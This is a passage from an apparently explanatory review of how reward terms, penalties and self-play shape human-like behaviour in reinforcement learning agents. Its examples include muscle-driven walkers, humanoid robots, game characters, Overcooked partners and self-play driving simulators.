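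Schumacher and colleagues trained agents on four body models and compared them with a reflex controller, which uses hand-designed rules to set muscle commands from signals such as muscle length and force. They could get the reflex controller to walk with only the simplest body, which moves in two dimensions. The match is again the share of the walking cycle spent within the human range. The uneven ground was a ten-metre course of tiles tilted by up to 5 degrees, and the learned agents had trained only on flat ground.

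| Body and controller | Match | Average cubed muscle activity | Distance on uneven ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 muscles, reflex | 0.68 | 0.041 | 2.46 m |
| 18 muscles, learned | 0.67 | 0.013 | 10.42 m |
| 22 muscles, learned | 0.73 | 0.015 | 5.60 m |
| 90 muscles, learned | 0.50 | 0.017 | 10.59 m |
| 80 muscles, learned | 0.43 | 0.013 | Not available |

On the 18-muscle body, the learned agent matched people about as well as the reflex controller and walked four times as far on uneven ground, although the researchers thought the reflex controller's gait looked more natural. The 22-muscle agent matched people best but walked only about half as far as the other two learned agents.

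The gaits were less human-like on the complex bodies. The 90-muscle agent bent its knees too little, and the 80-muscle agent swayed from side to side. In human walking, the upward force from the ground peaks twice in each step, as the foot takes the weight and again as it pushes off. The ground force on the 80-muscle agent lacked these peaks.

The reward may not have caused the difference between those two bodies. The 80-muscle body ran in a different simulator from the other three, with tendons that can't stretch and a simpler model of foot contact with the ground. The researchers think these features may explain its poorer gait, but its muscles are also arranged differently, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

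The researchers used human records to set w₁ to w₄ and then to pick the most human-like gait from ten training runs, so the scores show the reward at its best. This selection probably improved the 80-muscle body's scores most, because its results varied more between training runs and its average return was much lower. A designer with no human records would have to choose a gait by eye. The body models have no arms, so the reward has not been tested on arm swing.

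### Removing and replacing the costs

To test what each part contributed, the researchers retrained the agents with parts of the reward missing and averaged the results over ten runs. The full reward gave the best match and the lowest muscle activity. Removing the cubed-activity term made the agents use more effort. Removing every effort cost, along with the cap on commands, made the gait less human, and removing the pain costs as well gave the worst match.

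None of these tests removed the pain costs while keeping the effort costs, the combination that should produce over-extended knees. The evidence for that failure is therefore the researchers' description rather than a measured comparison.

Schumacher and colleagues also tried other costs, with worse results. A constant effort weight, an estimate of metabolic energy, and the cost of transport (the energy used per metre travelled) sometimes led to low muscle activity, but the movements matched the human records less closely. Higher powers of muscle activity and penalties on joint angles instead of joint torques did not help. Prescribing a stepping rhythm, holding certain joints at set angles and discouraging the torso from turning all produced stable walking, but the agents did not save effort or move naturally. The researchers suspect that saving energy is too weak an incentive for an algorithm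 as flexible as reinforcement learning, because it can find low-energy ways to walk that no person uses.

Kim and Lee found nearly the opposite with a 120-muscle body. Their reward included metabolic energy from the start, along with terms for an upright torso, a level pelvis, speed, direction and staying up. Without the energy term, the agent fell over immediately and learned nothing. With squared muscle activity in its place, the agent could not move forward properly.

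The timing of the energy reward also mattered. An agent penalised at every timestep for its rate of energy use walked only four or five steps. An agent scored once per episode on its cost of transport fell over without learning to move forward. An agent trained first on the rate of energy use and then on the cost of transport learned to walk steadily, after about ten days of training in total. Kim and Lee think that the first cost quickly steadies the body and the second then encourages the agent to cover more ground.

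The two studies don't show which measure of effort is best, because they used different bodies, learning algorithms and additional reward terms, and Kim and Lee don't compare their agent numerically with people. They do note that it kept its arms still and landed on the front of its foot. Both teams found that no fixed effort cost worked throughout training, and this finding is better supported than either team's choice of formula.

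For running, Schumacher and colleagues replaced the reward's speed term with the speed itself, so that faster was always better, and dropped the effort costs because people don't save energy in a sprint. The agents then crossed their legs and knocked them together, hopping instead of running. A penalty for contact between body parts, which the researchers count as a kind of pain, stopped this. The agents reached top speeds of 5.0 to 6.5 metres per second, but they moved less like humans than they did when walking, and bent their knees too little. The same penalty had not helped in walking, so a set of costs tuned for one movement may be incomplete for another.

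### Rewards with many terms

Another test of written rewards came from a competition at the 2019 NeurIPS conference on machine learning. Song and colleagues gave 323 teams a simulated body with 22 muscles and asked them to make it walk at changing speeds and in changing directions. Each trial lasted up to 25 seconds, and the reward had these parts:

- 0.1 for every hundredth of a second without falling, up to 250 in total
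- 10 for every second spent taking steps, up to another 250
- a penalty of 3 times the gap between the intended and actual movement during each step
- a penalty equal to the squared activity of all the muscles, added up over time
- 500 for reaching each of two targets and staying there

The reward compares average speeds over a whole step, because a walker's speed naturally rises and falls during the step. The bonuses and penalties depend on time, so the agent gains nothing by taking many tiny steps.

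Only three teams completed the task, each scoring more than 1,300 out of 1,500. None trained its agent on recorded movement. The winning agent walked fairly naturally and could turn around in a single step, but its gait was less human-like than those of earlier, more specialised controllers. The second- and third-placed agents often shuffled sideways towards the target.

Song and colleagues blame the breadth of the task and the tendency of these algorithms to settle on the first gait that works. The weights may also have contributed. If squared activity averages 0.05 per muscle, the effort penalty is about 28 points in a full trial, less than 2% of the maximum score, so an agent could double its effort with little effect on its ranking.

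The winning team got a more natural gait by changing the order of training instead of the reward. Their agent first learned to run fast, then more slowly, and finally to walk. Song and colleagues suggest this worked because a body has few ways of sprinting and many ways of moving slowly, so an agent that starts from a sprint is more likely to end up with a human walk. The last goal the team introduced was saving muscle effort, which fits the finding that a strong effort cost is harmful early in training. Other top teams added a penalty for crossing the legs.

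Su and Gutierrez-Farewik adapted the competition's reward for a two-dimensional body with 18 muscles. They added a penalty for tilting the pelvis and set the weights by trial and error. When they removed the speed penalty, the agent walked at 1.45 metres per second, close to the 1.41 at which their eight adult volunteers chose to walk. Its hip and knee angles correlated with the human ones at 0.97 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match in shape.

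The agent's ankle motion barely correlated with human ankle motion (0.09). A person's shin rolls forward over the foot before the foot pushes off, but the agent's foot pointed increasingly downward throughout the step. The good results were also partly due to the policy, which was a reflex model of human walking with 37 adjustable parameters instead of a general neural network. This limited the agent to broadly human gaits before the reward had any effect.

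### Humanoid robots without motion capture

A robot has motors instead of muscles, so muscle effort doesn't apply to it, and the walk that uses the least electricity may not resemble a human one. Recent work on robots has therefore tended to reward visible features of human walking or use a simple physical model of it.

Peng, Bao and Zhou (2025), in *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion*, took the first approach with the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot. Their reward has terms for keeping the supporting knee straight, lifting the feet clear of the ground and placing them in a regular rhythm. Robots trained by reinforcement learning often walk in a crouch. The straight-knee term corrects this, whereas the pain cost prevents the opposite fault.

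Another term encourages the arms to swing. Each leg that swings forward tends to twist the body, and people counter this by swinging the opposite arm. The term is

−L² − 0.4(L_left − L_right)²

where L is the angular momentum of the whole body about a vertical axis, meaning its amount of twist, and L_left and L_right are the contributions of the arms. The first part is best when the arms cancel the twist of the legs. An arm swinging forwards on the left twists the body in the same direction as an arm swinging backwards on the right, so the second part is best when the arms alternate.

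Some of these terms would conflict if they all applied at once. Running needs a strong push-off and short contact with the ground, while standing needs both feet still. The reward therefore switches terms on and off depending on whether the robot should be standing, walking, running or changing between them. In simulation, the robot followed speed commands of up to 3 metres per second, and its arms cancelled most of the twist from its legs. The real robot walked, stood and stopped smoothly, but did not run. Peng and colleagues judged its movement natural but did not measure it against human movement.

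The drawback of rewarding features directly is that the designer must know every feature that matters and write a term for each. Schumacher and colleagues had poor results when they prescribed a rhythm to their muscle-driven bodies. An effort cost can produce features that nobody listed, but it relies on a body whose least effortful movements are human-like.

In *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion*, Liu and Lau (2025) trained a simulated humanoid to imitate a simpler model, a weight on two springy legs that was rewarded only for moving at a set speed. They recorded five numbers from the simpler model, which gave the height of the weight and the positions of the feet. The humanoid then trained by adversarial imitation, with a discriminator comparing these numbers with the humanoid's own. At 1 and 4 metres per second, the humanoid's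 gait was stable and symmetrical, and it tracked its reference much more closely than an agent trained on reward alone. This is weak evidence of human-likeness, however, because the reference was the springy model, which has no knees or arms and so provides no information about how to move them.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GaitSpan*, also used a spring, but put it into the reward. They wanted a robot that could already walk to jog and run without learning each gait separately. Their method keeps the walking policy fixed and runs it with its internal clock at several rates. A second network learns to blend the resulting actions for each speed, and a third adds small corrections. The reward uses no recorded human movement. It describes running physically, treating each leg as a spring that should compress on landing, rebound and carry the body into the air. The researchers report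 one policy that moves smoothly from walking to running-like gaits, on five robot bodies and on outdoor ground it had not trained on.

A robot can look human without moving by human mechanics. *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared a Unitree G1 with 22 adults at 28 walking speeds. The robot used the manufacturer's controller, which had learned partly by imitation, so this is not a case of working without demonstrations. Its hip and knee angles followed the human pattern well at most speeds, with correlations usually above 0.8, but it drove itself forward mainly with its knees and pushed off weakly with its ankles. At low speeds its left and right legs also did unequal amounts of work, and at half a metre per second the difference was about eleven times the human value on the researchers' index. The robot walked on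 the floor and the people on a treadmill, but that seems unlikely to explain differences of this size.

Feng and colleagues suggest rewarding ankle push-off and left-right symmetry, and building springier feet. Springier feet may matter more than any reward term, because people store energy in their tendons as the ankle bends and release it as they push off, which a rigid motor can't do. Simulations with rigid tendons show similar faults. Su and Gutierrez-Farewik's agent moved its ankle wrongly, and Kim and Lee's landed on the wrong part of its foot. Elastic tendons don't fix this completely, since the ankles were still slightly off in those of Schumacher and colleagues' body models that had them.

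## Penalties for habits people do not have

The costs for reaching and walking come from decades of research on human bodies. A character in a video game has no muscles to tire, and no comparable theory explains how people steer one. Designers in this position can work backwards from the agent's faults:

1. Train an agent on the task reward alone.
2. Watch it and name each habit that a person would not have.
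3. Write a rule that detects the habit, and add a penalty (a behavioural cost) whenever the rule applies.
4. Retrain the agent and watch it again.

The method requires no recordings of people, only somebody who can tell when the agent looks wrong.

### Three penalties for a game character

Milani and colleagues used it to improve their two baseline agents, whose reward covered only reaching the target quickly and safely. The agents swung the camera wildly or turned suddenly, often ran into walls, and sometimes moved more slowly than expected, so the researchers added three penalties:

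- a penalty for any quick change of camera angle above a threshold of 0.15
- 0.05 for hitting a wall
- 0.01 for moving less than 220 map units in a step

The researchers chose these values to fit the existing reward and experts' views of what mattered most. Leaving discounting aside, a collision carries the same penalty as five extra steps at the existing 0.01 each, so a detour of up to four steps to avoid one increases the total reward. An agent that scrapes along a wall for 20 steps incurs collision penalties equal to the task bonus of 1. The researchers call this reward shaping, but the penalties are not potential-based, so they can change which policy is best.

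The new agent could also steer more finely. The old agents had eight actions: do nothing, go forward, or turn 30, 45 or 90 degrees to either side. The new one had fourteen, with turns of 18, 36, 45, 54, 72 and 90 degrees. It could turn 18 degrees to the right in one action. The old agents could get no closer than 15 degrees, by turning 45 degrees right and then 30 degrees left, which looks like a wobble.

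The new agent passed a judge test that both old agents failed. It differed from one of them only in the penalties and the finer steering, so these two changes together probably explain the improvement, but the experiment does not show which was responsible. Finer steering could have reduced the sudden turns without any penalty, and smoothness was one of the qualities judges mentioned most. Training one agent with only the penalties and another with only the finer steering would separate the two effects.

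### Counting shakes and spins

Ho and colleagues developed a more general method after watching an agent play Banana Collector, a game in which a character gathers yellow bananas and avoids blue ones. The agent scored well but kept shaking from side to side and spinning round. Both movements help an agent search for targets. Drawing on Fujii's work on biological limits, Ho and colleagues suggest that people avoid these movements because they are tiring.

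The shaking cost covers the last eight horizontal actions, each of which is left, right or no turn. It counts the reversals, where a left and a right follow each other with nothing but "no turn" between them, and divides by seven, the largest possible count. Suppose the last eight actions are

left, left, right, none, left, none, right, right

The direction changes three times, so the penalty is 3/7, or 0.43. If the next action is left, the oldest action drops out and the new one adds a fourth reversal, which raises the penalty to 4/7. The agent acts once every four frames at 50 frames a second, so eight actions take about two thirds of a second.

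The spinning cost is 1 each time the agent completes a full circle in one direction. In the experiments, the behavioural cost at each step was the sum of the two.

The penalty for a single reversal is larger than it looks from the formula, because the agent incurs it again at every step until the reversal leaves the window. A reversal between neighbouring actions stays in the window for seven steps at 1/7 each, so the total penalty is 1, equal to the penalty for a full spin and the reward for a yellow banana.

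Both penalties depend on earlier actions, which a single screen image does not show. So a designer who copies these penalties should probably give the agent its recent actions as an input.

### A minimum score instead of a maximum cost

The usual way to combine a score with a cost is to maximise the score while keeping the cost below a limit. Ho and colleagues do the reverse:

minimise C(π) subject to V(π) ≥ 0.8 V_max

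Here C(π) is the total behavioural cost that a policy π incurs on average, V(π) is its average return from the task, and V_max is the best return without behavioural costs.

They argue that a minimum score is easier to choose than a limit on shaking. An agent has to shake a little to collect bananas efficiently, and nobody knows how much until they have run experiments. If the limit is too strict, training may stall or produce a poor player. To choose a minimum score, the designer can train an agent without the penalties, see how well it does, and decide how much of that score to give up.

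To train an agent this way, the designer subtracts the behavioural cost from the task reward and lets the weight on the cost change with the agent's performance. The standard mathematics for constrained problems leads to the weight

1 / [λ + μ(V_min − V)]

where V is the current return, V_min is the minimum score, and λ and μ are positive numbers. The weight is small while the agent is far below the minimum and grows as the agent approaches it. Above the minimum, the denominator can reach zero and the weight becomes infinite. One version of the method, AB-CPO, uses this formula and adjusts λ during training. The main version, ABC-RL, replaces the formula with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve:

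weight = W / (1 + exp[−(V_avg − V_min)/h])

V_avg is the average return over the last ten episodes, W is the largest weight allowed, and h sets how gradually the weight rises.

Suppose the best score without behavioural costs is 50, so the minimum is 40, and let W = 1 and h = 4.

| Average score | Weight on the behavioural cost |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.007 |
| 36 | 0.27 |
| 40 | 0.50 |
| 48 | 0.88 |

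At a score of 20, the penalty for a reversal is less than a hundredth of a banana, so the agent can learn the game almost as if there were no penalty. At 48, it is nearly nine tenths of a banana. If the penalty then lowers the score, the weight falls again. Schumacher and colleagues' adaptive effort weight for walking follows the same principle. The sigmoid does not guarantee the minimum score, because the weight is still half its maximum when the score is exactly at the minimum.

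*Value constrained model-free continuous control* (Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) had already used this formulation to stop simulated robots from switching rapidly between extreme commands, although Ho and colleagues present it as new. Bohez and colleagues rewarded a four-legged robot for speed and penalised its power use. The robot stood still with a high fixed penalty weight and ran the course at about 1.25 metres per second with lower ones. No fixed weight they tried produced a moderate speed.

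Capping the speed reward at the target speed helped. At a target of 0.5 metres per second, the best fixed weights resulted in an overshoot of 0.13 metres per second and power use of at least 251 watts, while a minimum-speed requirement resulted in an overshoot of 0.05 metres per second and power use of 143 watts. At a target of 0.1 metres per second, a fixed weight worked about as well as the minimum-speed requirement.

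A minimum score also lets the agent sacrifice any performance above it. When Bohez and colleagues required a simulated humanoid to earn at least 0.9 out of 1 for walking, it slowed down to save effort. Its average reward over the second half of the episode was 0.90, compared with 0.99 under the benchmark's original reward. A game agent with an 80% minimum may likewise give up a fifth of its score. That may not matter if the aim is human-like play, since people often score less than the agent.

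### Results in five games

In Banana Collector, Ho and colleagues trained four agents three times each, for a million steps per run. One had no behavioural penalties, two (ABC-RL and AB-CPO) had penalties with an adaptive weight, and one had penalties with a constant weight of 1. The agent without penalties scored highest. Both adaptive agents scored slightly lower, but they shook far less and almost never spun. The constant-weight agent scored lowest and almost never shook, but by the end it spun about as much as the agent without penalties.

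The constant weight was probably too high, since the penalty for each reversal was as large as the reward for a banana. Ho and colleagues tried only one constant, so a smaller one might have worked. The robot experiments included several constants, so they are better evidence for adapting the weight.

Eight people also played 80 games in total. All four agents outscored them. People hardly ever spun, and neither did the adaptive agents. AB-CPO shook about as much as people, and ABC-RL shook more than AB-CPO.

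The comparison covers only the two habits that the agents had trained to avoid. An agent could match people on both and still look mechanical, and the researchers did not ask anyone to judge the play. The match in shaking is also partly luck, because the method minimises shaking instead of aiming for a human amount. With a lower minimum score or a larger weight, the agent might have moved more steadily than any person.

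The other four games came from DMLab-30, a collection of first-person 3D environments. This time the researchers compared ABC-RL with a constant penalty weight and with no penalty. In a game of collecting objects and a puzzle with keys and doors, ABC-RL scored about as well as the agent without penalties and almost stopped shaking and spinning. In laser tag, the agent without penalties shook and spun a lot at first but only slightly by the end, so there was little left for a penalty to correct.

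The fourth game was a water maze, in which the agent has to find a hidden platform and then remember where it is. ABC-RL again almost stopped shaking and spinning, but it scored less than the agent without penalties, and its score kept rising and falling. Ho and colleagues think the agent needs these movements to search. When its score is high, the weight on the penalty rises and the agent searches less. It then finds the platform less often, so its score falls and the weight comes down.

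People who are looking for something also turn to look around, so the penalty in this game may have suppressed human-like behaviour as well as useful behaviour, although the researchers did not record people playing the game. They do not say how to define a penalty that avoids this problem.

One possible solution is to vary the penalty's weight with the situation, so that the penalty for turning is small during a search and large once the agent knows where to go. Bohez and colleagues found that a single weight made their robot swing between moving too fast and too slowly, while a separate weight for each state kept it closer to the target speed. Neither study tested this on a search task.

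### Balancing a longer list

Each additional penalty makes the weights harder to set by hand. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a target in a game-like arena. The agents also had to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. The researchers tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, in every combination. With the marker requirement alone, every weight led agents to meet it, and many also produced good navigation. With the marker and lava requirements, only 2 of 49 combinations achieved both compliance and good navigation. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did.

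For this reason, Roy and colleagues prefer to set a limit on each habit and let training find the weights. The designer states how often the agent may do something, and the weight on that habit rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent stays within it. This is the usual formulation, which Ho and colleagues reversed. Setting a limit works well when the designer knows how often people do something. If people spin 1% of the time, the limit can be 1%, whereas minimising spinning pushes the agent towards never doing it.

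With five limits on its behaviour, the agent learned to obey them all but no longer learned to reach the target. Roy and colleagues then also required it to succeed in at least 99% of episodes, and it learned to do both.

### What a list leaves out

A list of penalties corrects only the faults that somebody noticed, and only as the rules define them. The spinning rule counts full circles, so an agent that turns 350 degrees and then back receives no penalty for spinning. A rule can also penalise behaviour that people do have. The penalty for slow movement in the navigation game applies equally to an agent that dawdles and one that pauses to look around.

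An agent may also avoid one penalty by adopting a different odd habit. A penalty on shaking, for example, can encourage spinning. The easiest way to avoid reversing direction is to turn only one way, and an agent that turns only left has to turn 270 degrees to face something on its right. This may partly explain why the constant-weight agent stopped shaking but kept spinning, though Ho and colleagues attribute the result to the shaking penalty outweighing everything else. The agent did not spin more than the one without penalties, so there is no clear evidence that spinning replaced shaking.

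A new game usually needs a new list of penalties. Shaking and spinning are meaningless in Pokémon Red, where the character moves from tile to tile. *PokeRL* (2026) describes penalties for that game intended to stop an agent from getting stuck in loops. The agent loses reward for visiting a tile more than three times, for repeating patterns such as alternating between two buttons, and for repeatedly returning to the same small area. These rules would also discourage pacing back and forth in long grass, which human players often do to meet wild creatures. The agent also earns a small bonus for breaking out of a repeated pattern. If that bonus were larger than the penalty for the pattern, the agent could gain reward by starting loops in order to leave them.

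According to *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026), most work on legged and humanoid robots penalises the rate at which actions change. This reduces jitter in any task, but the designer still has to balance the penalty against the task by hand. A related method, which penalises how strongly the policy's action responds to small changes in its input, requires less adjustment for each task but much more computing. Neither method covers habits that depend on the surroundings, such as walking into walls.

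Guo and colleagues, three of whom also worked on ABC-RL, turned to demonstrations instead, partly because such lists take effort to write.

A short list of penalties can still be enough for a narrow task. The navigation agent only had to run from one place to another, and three penalties plus finer steering made it hard to tell from a person in short clips. An agent can behave oddly in only a few ways in a task like this, and an observer can see most of them in an afternoon. Milani and colleagues do not claim that the same agent would work in other games. In the full version of their own game, players also fight, collect items and work in teams, and a designer would have to watch for new faults in each activity.

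## Behaving like a person among other people

A penalty for hitting walls works partly because walls stay still, but other people move, and the best action often depends on what they do next. There may also be several equally good conventions for sharing a space, as long as everyone follows the same one. A task reward then gives the agent no reason to prefer the convention people use.

### Two walkers in a corridor

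Suppose two walkers approach each other in a corridor, and each keeps to their own left or right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass and each earns 1. Otherwise, they meet face to face and each earns 0.

| | Other walker keeps left | Other walker keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| Agent keeps right | 0 | 1 |

If the other walker keeps left with probability q, keeping left earns an average reward of q and keeping right earns 1 − q. The agent should therefore choose whichever side the other walker uses more. "Everyone keeps left" and "everyone keeps right" are both conventions that nobody gains by breaking alone, which game theorists call equilibria.

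Self-play, which trains an agent alongside copies of itself, can settle on keeping left or keeping right. An untrained agent might happen to keep left 52% of the time. Its copy does the same, so keeping left earns 0.52 on average and keeping right earns 0.48, and training strengthens the habit until the agent always keeps left. An agent that starts at 48% ends up always keeping right. Both agents earn a perfect score with their copies, but among people who keep right 95% of the time, the agent that keeps right passes successfully in 95% of meetings and the agent that keeps left does so in 5%.

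A designer who knows the local custom can reward it, but a small bonus may not be enough. With a bonus of 0.1, keeping right earns 1.1 − q, so keeping left is still better when q is above 0.55. A run that starts at 60% left will settle on the left, even though both walkers would earn more on the right. Only a bonus above 1 makes keeping right the better choice whatever the other walker does.

Wrongly expecting a person to play perfectly does less harm in a two-player contest than in a cooperative game. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games in which the person makes a mistake. The agent gets a reward of 7 instead of the 3 it expected in the contest, but only 1 instead of 8 in the cooperative game. Self-play can therefore produce agents that are champions at Go but poor partners for people.

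### Sharing a kitchen

Carroll and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it on a plate. Both earn the same reward for each soup. Some agents trained by self-play or within a population of other agents. Another trained with a model of a human partner, made by behavioural cloning from recorded games.

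Sixty people each played with one type of agent in five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model earned more than the other two types in three kitchens and about as much as the better of them in the remaining two kitchens.

In one ring-shaped kitchen, the cooks had to move round without blocking each other. For each part of the task, the self-play agents usually expected movement in one direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise. People used both directions, so the agents often collided with them and kept pushing until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot and waited for its soup while the person filled the bottom one.

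The gap between the agents was smaller with real people than with a simulated person. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the agents' habits. A team's score can therefore hide an agent's inhuman behaviour.

The researchers also considered whether the human model helped only because it was erratic, which would have exposed the agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely, but a later experiment suggests that variety does explain much of the benefit. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced a method called Fictitious Co-Play:

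1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random start.
2. Save a copy of each agent before training, halfway to its final score, and at the end.
3. Stop these 96 partners from learning, and train a new agent to cooperate with all of them.

The different starts produce different conventions, and the saved copies differ in skill. In the corridor, if half the partners keep left and half keep right, an agent that always uses one side earns 0.5 on average. An agent that watches which way its partner is leaning and chooses the same side can earn nearly 1.

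Strouse and colleagues had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with a mixture of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent served the most soup on average, and people preferred it to agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with a human model. Removing the less skilled partners from the Fictitious Co-Play agent's training cut its average deliveries with a simulated person from 10.6 to 4.7.

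The result does not show that human data is useless, because a better human model might have produced a stronger rival. The model in this study learned from half of five recorded games per kitchen, compared with half of about sixteen in the study by Carroll and colleagues.

A good partner also need not behave like a person. Participants said which partner they preferred, but they didn't say which seemed human. The Fictitious Co-Play agent divided its work between two pots about as evenly as people did, but it moved in 35% of time steps, more than the other agents in most kitchens, while people rarely moved.

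Later work has added more kinds of variety. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that people playing Overcooked follow several conventions. Ordinary self-play produced a convention that suited only half of the situations that depended on a particular one. Carroll and colleagues had suggested training one agent on many kitchen layouts, so that it could not rely on habits specific to one layout. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both partners and layouts, and reports better coordination than earlier methods, including Fictitious Co-Play. Its tests included games with 73 people.

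Training an agent with varied partners does not help it with human preferences that the task reward leaves out. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup. Partners trained on the task reward all learn to make onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may start a tomato soup, and the Fictitious Co-Play agent then spoils it. Training more partners from different random starts would not fix this, because the task reward favours onion soup in every run.

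### Driving among copies

The largest test of self-play without human data is in driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) built Gigaflow, a simulator that puts up to 150 road users on a map. A single policy controls all the cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. The reward covers reaching destinations, avoiding collisions, and staying centred in the lane and aligned with it. It also penalises running red lights or stop signs and exceeding limits on acceleration and jerk.

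Each road user has its own randomly chosen weights on these terms. The policy receives the weights of the road user it controls but not the others'. Some drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against traffic. Every driver must therefore cope with others whose intentions it can't see, much as the Fictitious Co-Play agent must with unfamiliar cooks.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen tried to build a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu and published their weights (*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, 2026). The main terms are below, where v is speed in metres per second and C is the driver's own weight for that term.

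| Event | Reward | Range of C |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the next point on the route | 0.25 | Fixed |
| Hitting another vehicle | −C(1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Hitting the edge of the road | −C(1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Crossing a red light | −C | 0 to 1 |
| Accelerating, braking or cornering at over 3 m/s² | −C per step | 0 to 0.01 |
| Facing directly against the lane | About −C per step | 0.000025 to 0.025 |

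At 10 metres per second, a driver with a collision weight of 1 loses 2 units of reward for hitting another vehicle, as much as it gains from eight route points, while a driver with a weight of 0.05 loses 0.1. With ten steps a second, a driver going against the lane can lose up to one route point's worth of reward every second, or a thousandth of that at the lowest weight.

The lane term also determines which side of the road the policy drives on. The map gives each lane a direction and the policy is rewarded for following it, so the designer supplies the convention. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained on reflected maps as well as normal ones, which presumably taught the policy to follow the lanes rather than prefer one side. One of their test sets included both left-hand and right-hand traffic.

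A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Without further training, the policy beat the previous best results on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax driving benchmarks. It also scored 0.62 for realism on a benchmark that compares simulated traffic with recorded traffic, ahead of several models that learned from human data.

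These results show that the policy drives competently, but they are weaker evidence of how it behaves among people. In nuPlan and Waymax, a rule-based driver model controlled the other cars, although in Waymax those cars followed paths people had driven. On Waymax, Sisask and colleagues list a score of 99.16% for Gigaflow and at most 99.07% for the recorded human driver, so a policy can score higher by driving differently from a person. *CaRL* (2025) reports 93.1 on nuPlan, close to Gigaflow's 93.8, using a simple reward and a thousandth of the data. It treats self-play as a possible later addition.

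Gigaflow's policy averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents in a test where every other road user was a copy of the same policy, with weights that favoured safety. As in the corridor, doing well among copies is weak evidence that a policy would do well among people.

### Who goes first at a junction

Sisask and colleagues examined which traffic rules their policy had learned. They set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line, timed so that the two would collide if neither changed speed. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of encounters. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one encounter.

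The cars had learned to avoid each other but not the human rule about who goes first. Their reward did not depend on which car went first, because Sisask and colleagues had left out any penalty at stop lines. They left it out because their map does not separate stop signs from yield signs, and they did not want cars to stop at an empty junction. They would rather reward giving way, but have not found a general method for detecting when a car does so.

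The policy also treated pedestrians inconsistently. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crossing. It gave way to 85% of those already walking, but usually by driving behind them instead of stopping. Cars sometimes exploited the red-light penalty, which applied only when they crossed a line in their own lane, by going round the line in the oncoming lane.

The Tartu policy was much weaker than Gigaflow overall and about a tenth of its size, so a larger model might behave more consistently. But scale alone gives the policy no incentive to choose the human order when both orders earn the same reward. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained driving policies for 100 billion agent steps and found that more self-play did not by itself prepare them for traffic that behaved differently from copies of themselves. This held for both a simple reward and one with added terms for comfort and lane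 position. The paper describes Gigaflow's varied weights as an effective remedy.

A shared reward may also be too crude for different kinds of road user. Gigaflow's pedestrians and cyclists use the same model of motion as its cars. *SHRED* (2026) gives each type its own dynamics, goals and reward, and still uses no demonstrations.

### Half an hour of human driving

The same problem appears in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory but depend on one another's support. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they have to infer one another's intentions from their moves. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained agents without human games. According to *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), that work showed that self-play can find effective strategies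 that do not fit with how people play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) later started self-play from a policy that imitated people and kept the agent's play close to that policy.

In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024), Cornelisse and Vinitsky applied this idea to driving. They added a small amount of human driving data, which made their agents more human-like and better at coordinating with recorded drivers. Their simulator was slow, so training took five days and covered only 200 traffic scenes. They could not test how much human data the method needed.

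The 2026 study by Cornelisse and colleagues measured this with a faster simulator. They first trained a policy to imitate a set of human recordings, then trained a driving agent by self-play with a penalty for departing from that policy's choices. The rest of the reward was 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Because the agent learns partly from recordings, this method belongs on the last rung of the ladder of human data. Even the version without the penalty used some human data, since its starting positions and destinations came from recorded traffic.

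With 30 minutes of recordings, the agent caused a collision with a replayed human driver in 0.7% of tests, down from 2.1%, and its realism score rose from 0.680 to 0.725. Ten minutes of recordings improved safety less, and 30 hours was no better than 30 minutes. However, the agent left the road more often, in 1.4% of tests instead of 0.6%, so its overall success rate stayed about the same.

A little human data may be enough if it is needed mainly to choose between conventions that are already about equally good. In the corridor, a designer needs to know only which side people use. The agents anchored to human driving gave way more often at junctions, kept longer gaps and avoided cutting in.

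Much of the improvement may have come from slowing the agents down rather than from teaching them human conventions. Agents without the penalty reached their destinations in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for those with it. Their position differed from the human driver's by 13.3 metres along the road but only 2.4 metres across it. They mostly took human routes too fast, because discounting favours earlier arrival. This is a fault in the reward that a term penalising speed or acceleration might have corrected. The researchers compared their method with a bare task reward, not with the fuller reward used in Gigaflow, so the result does not show that written reward terms would have failed.

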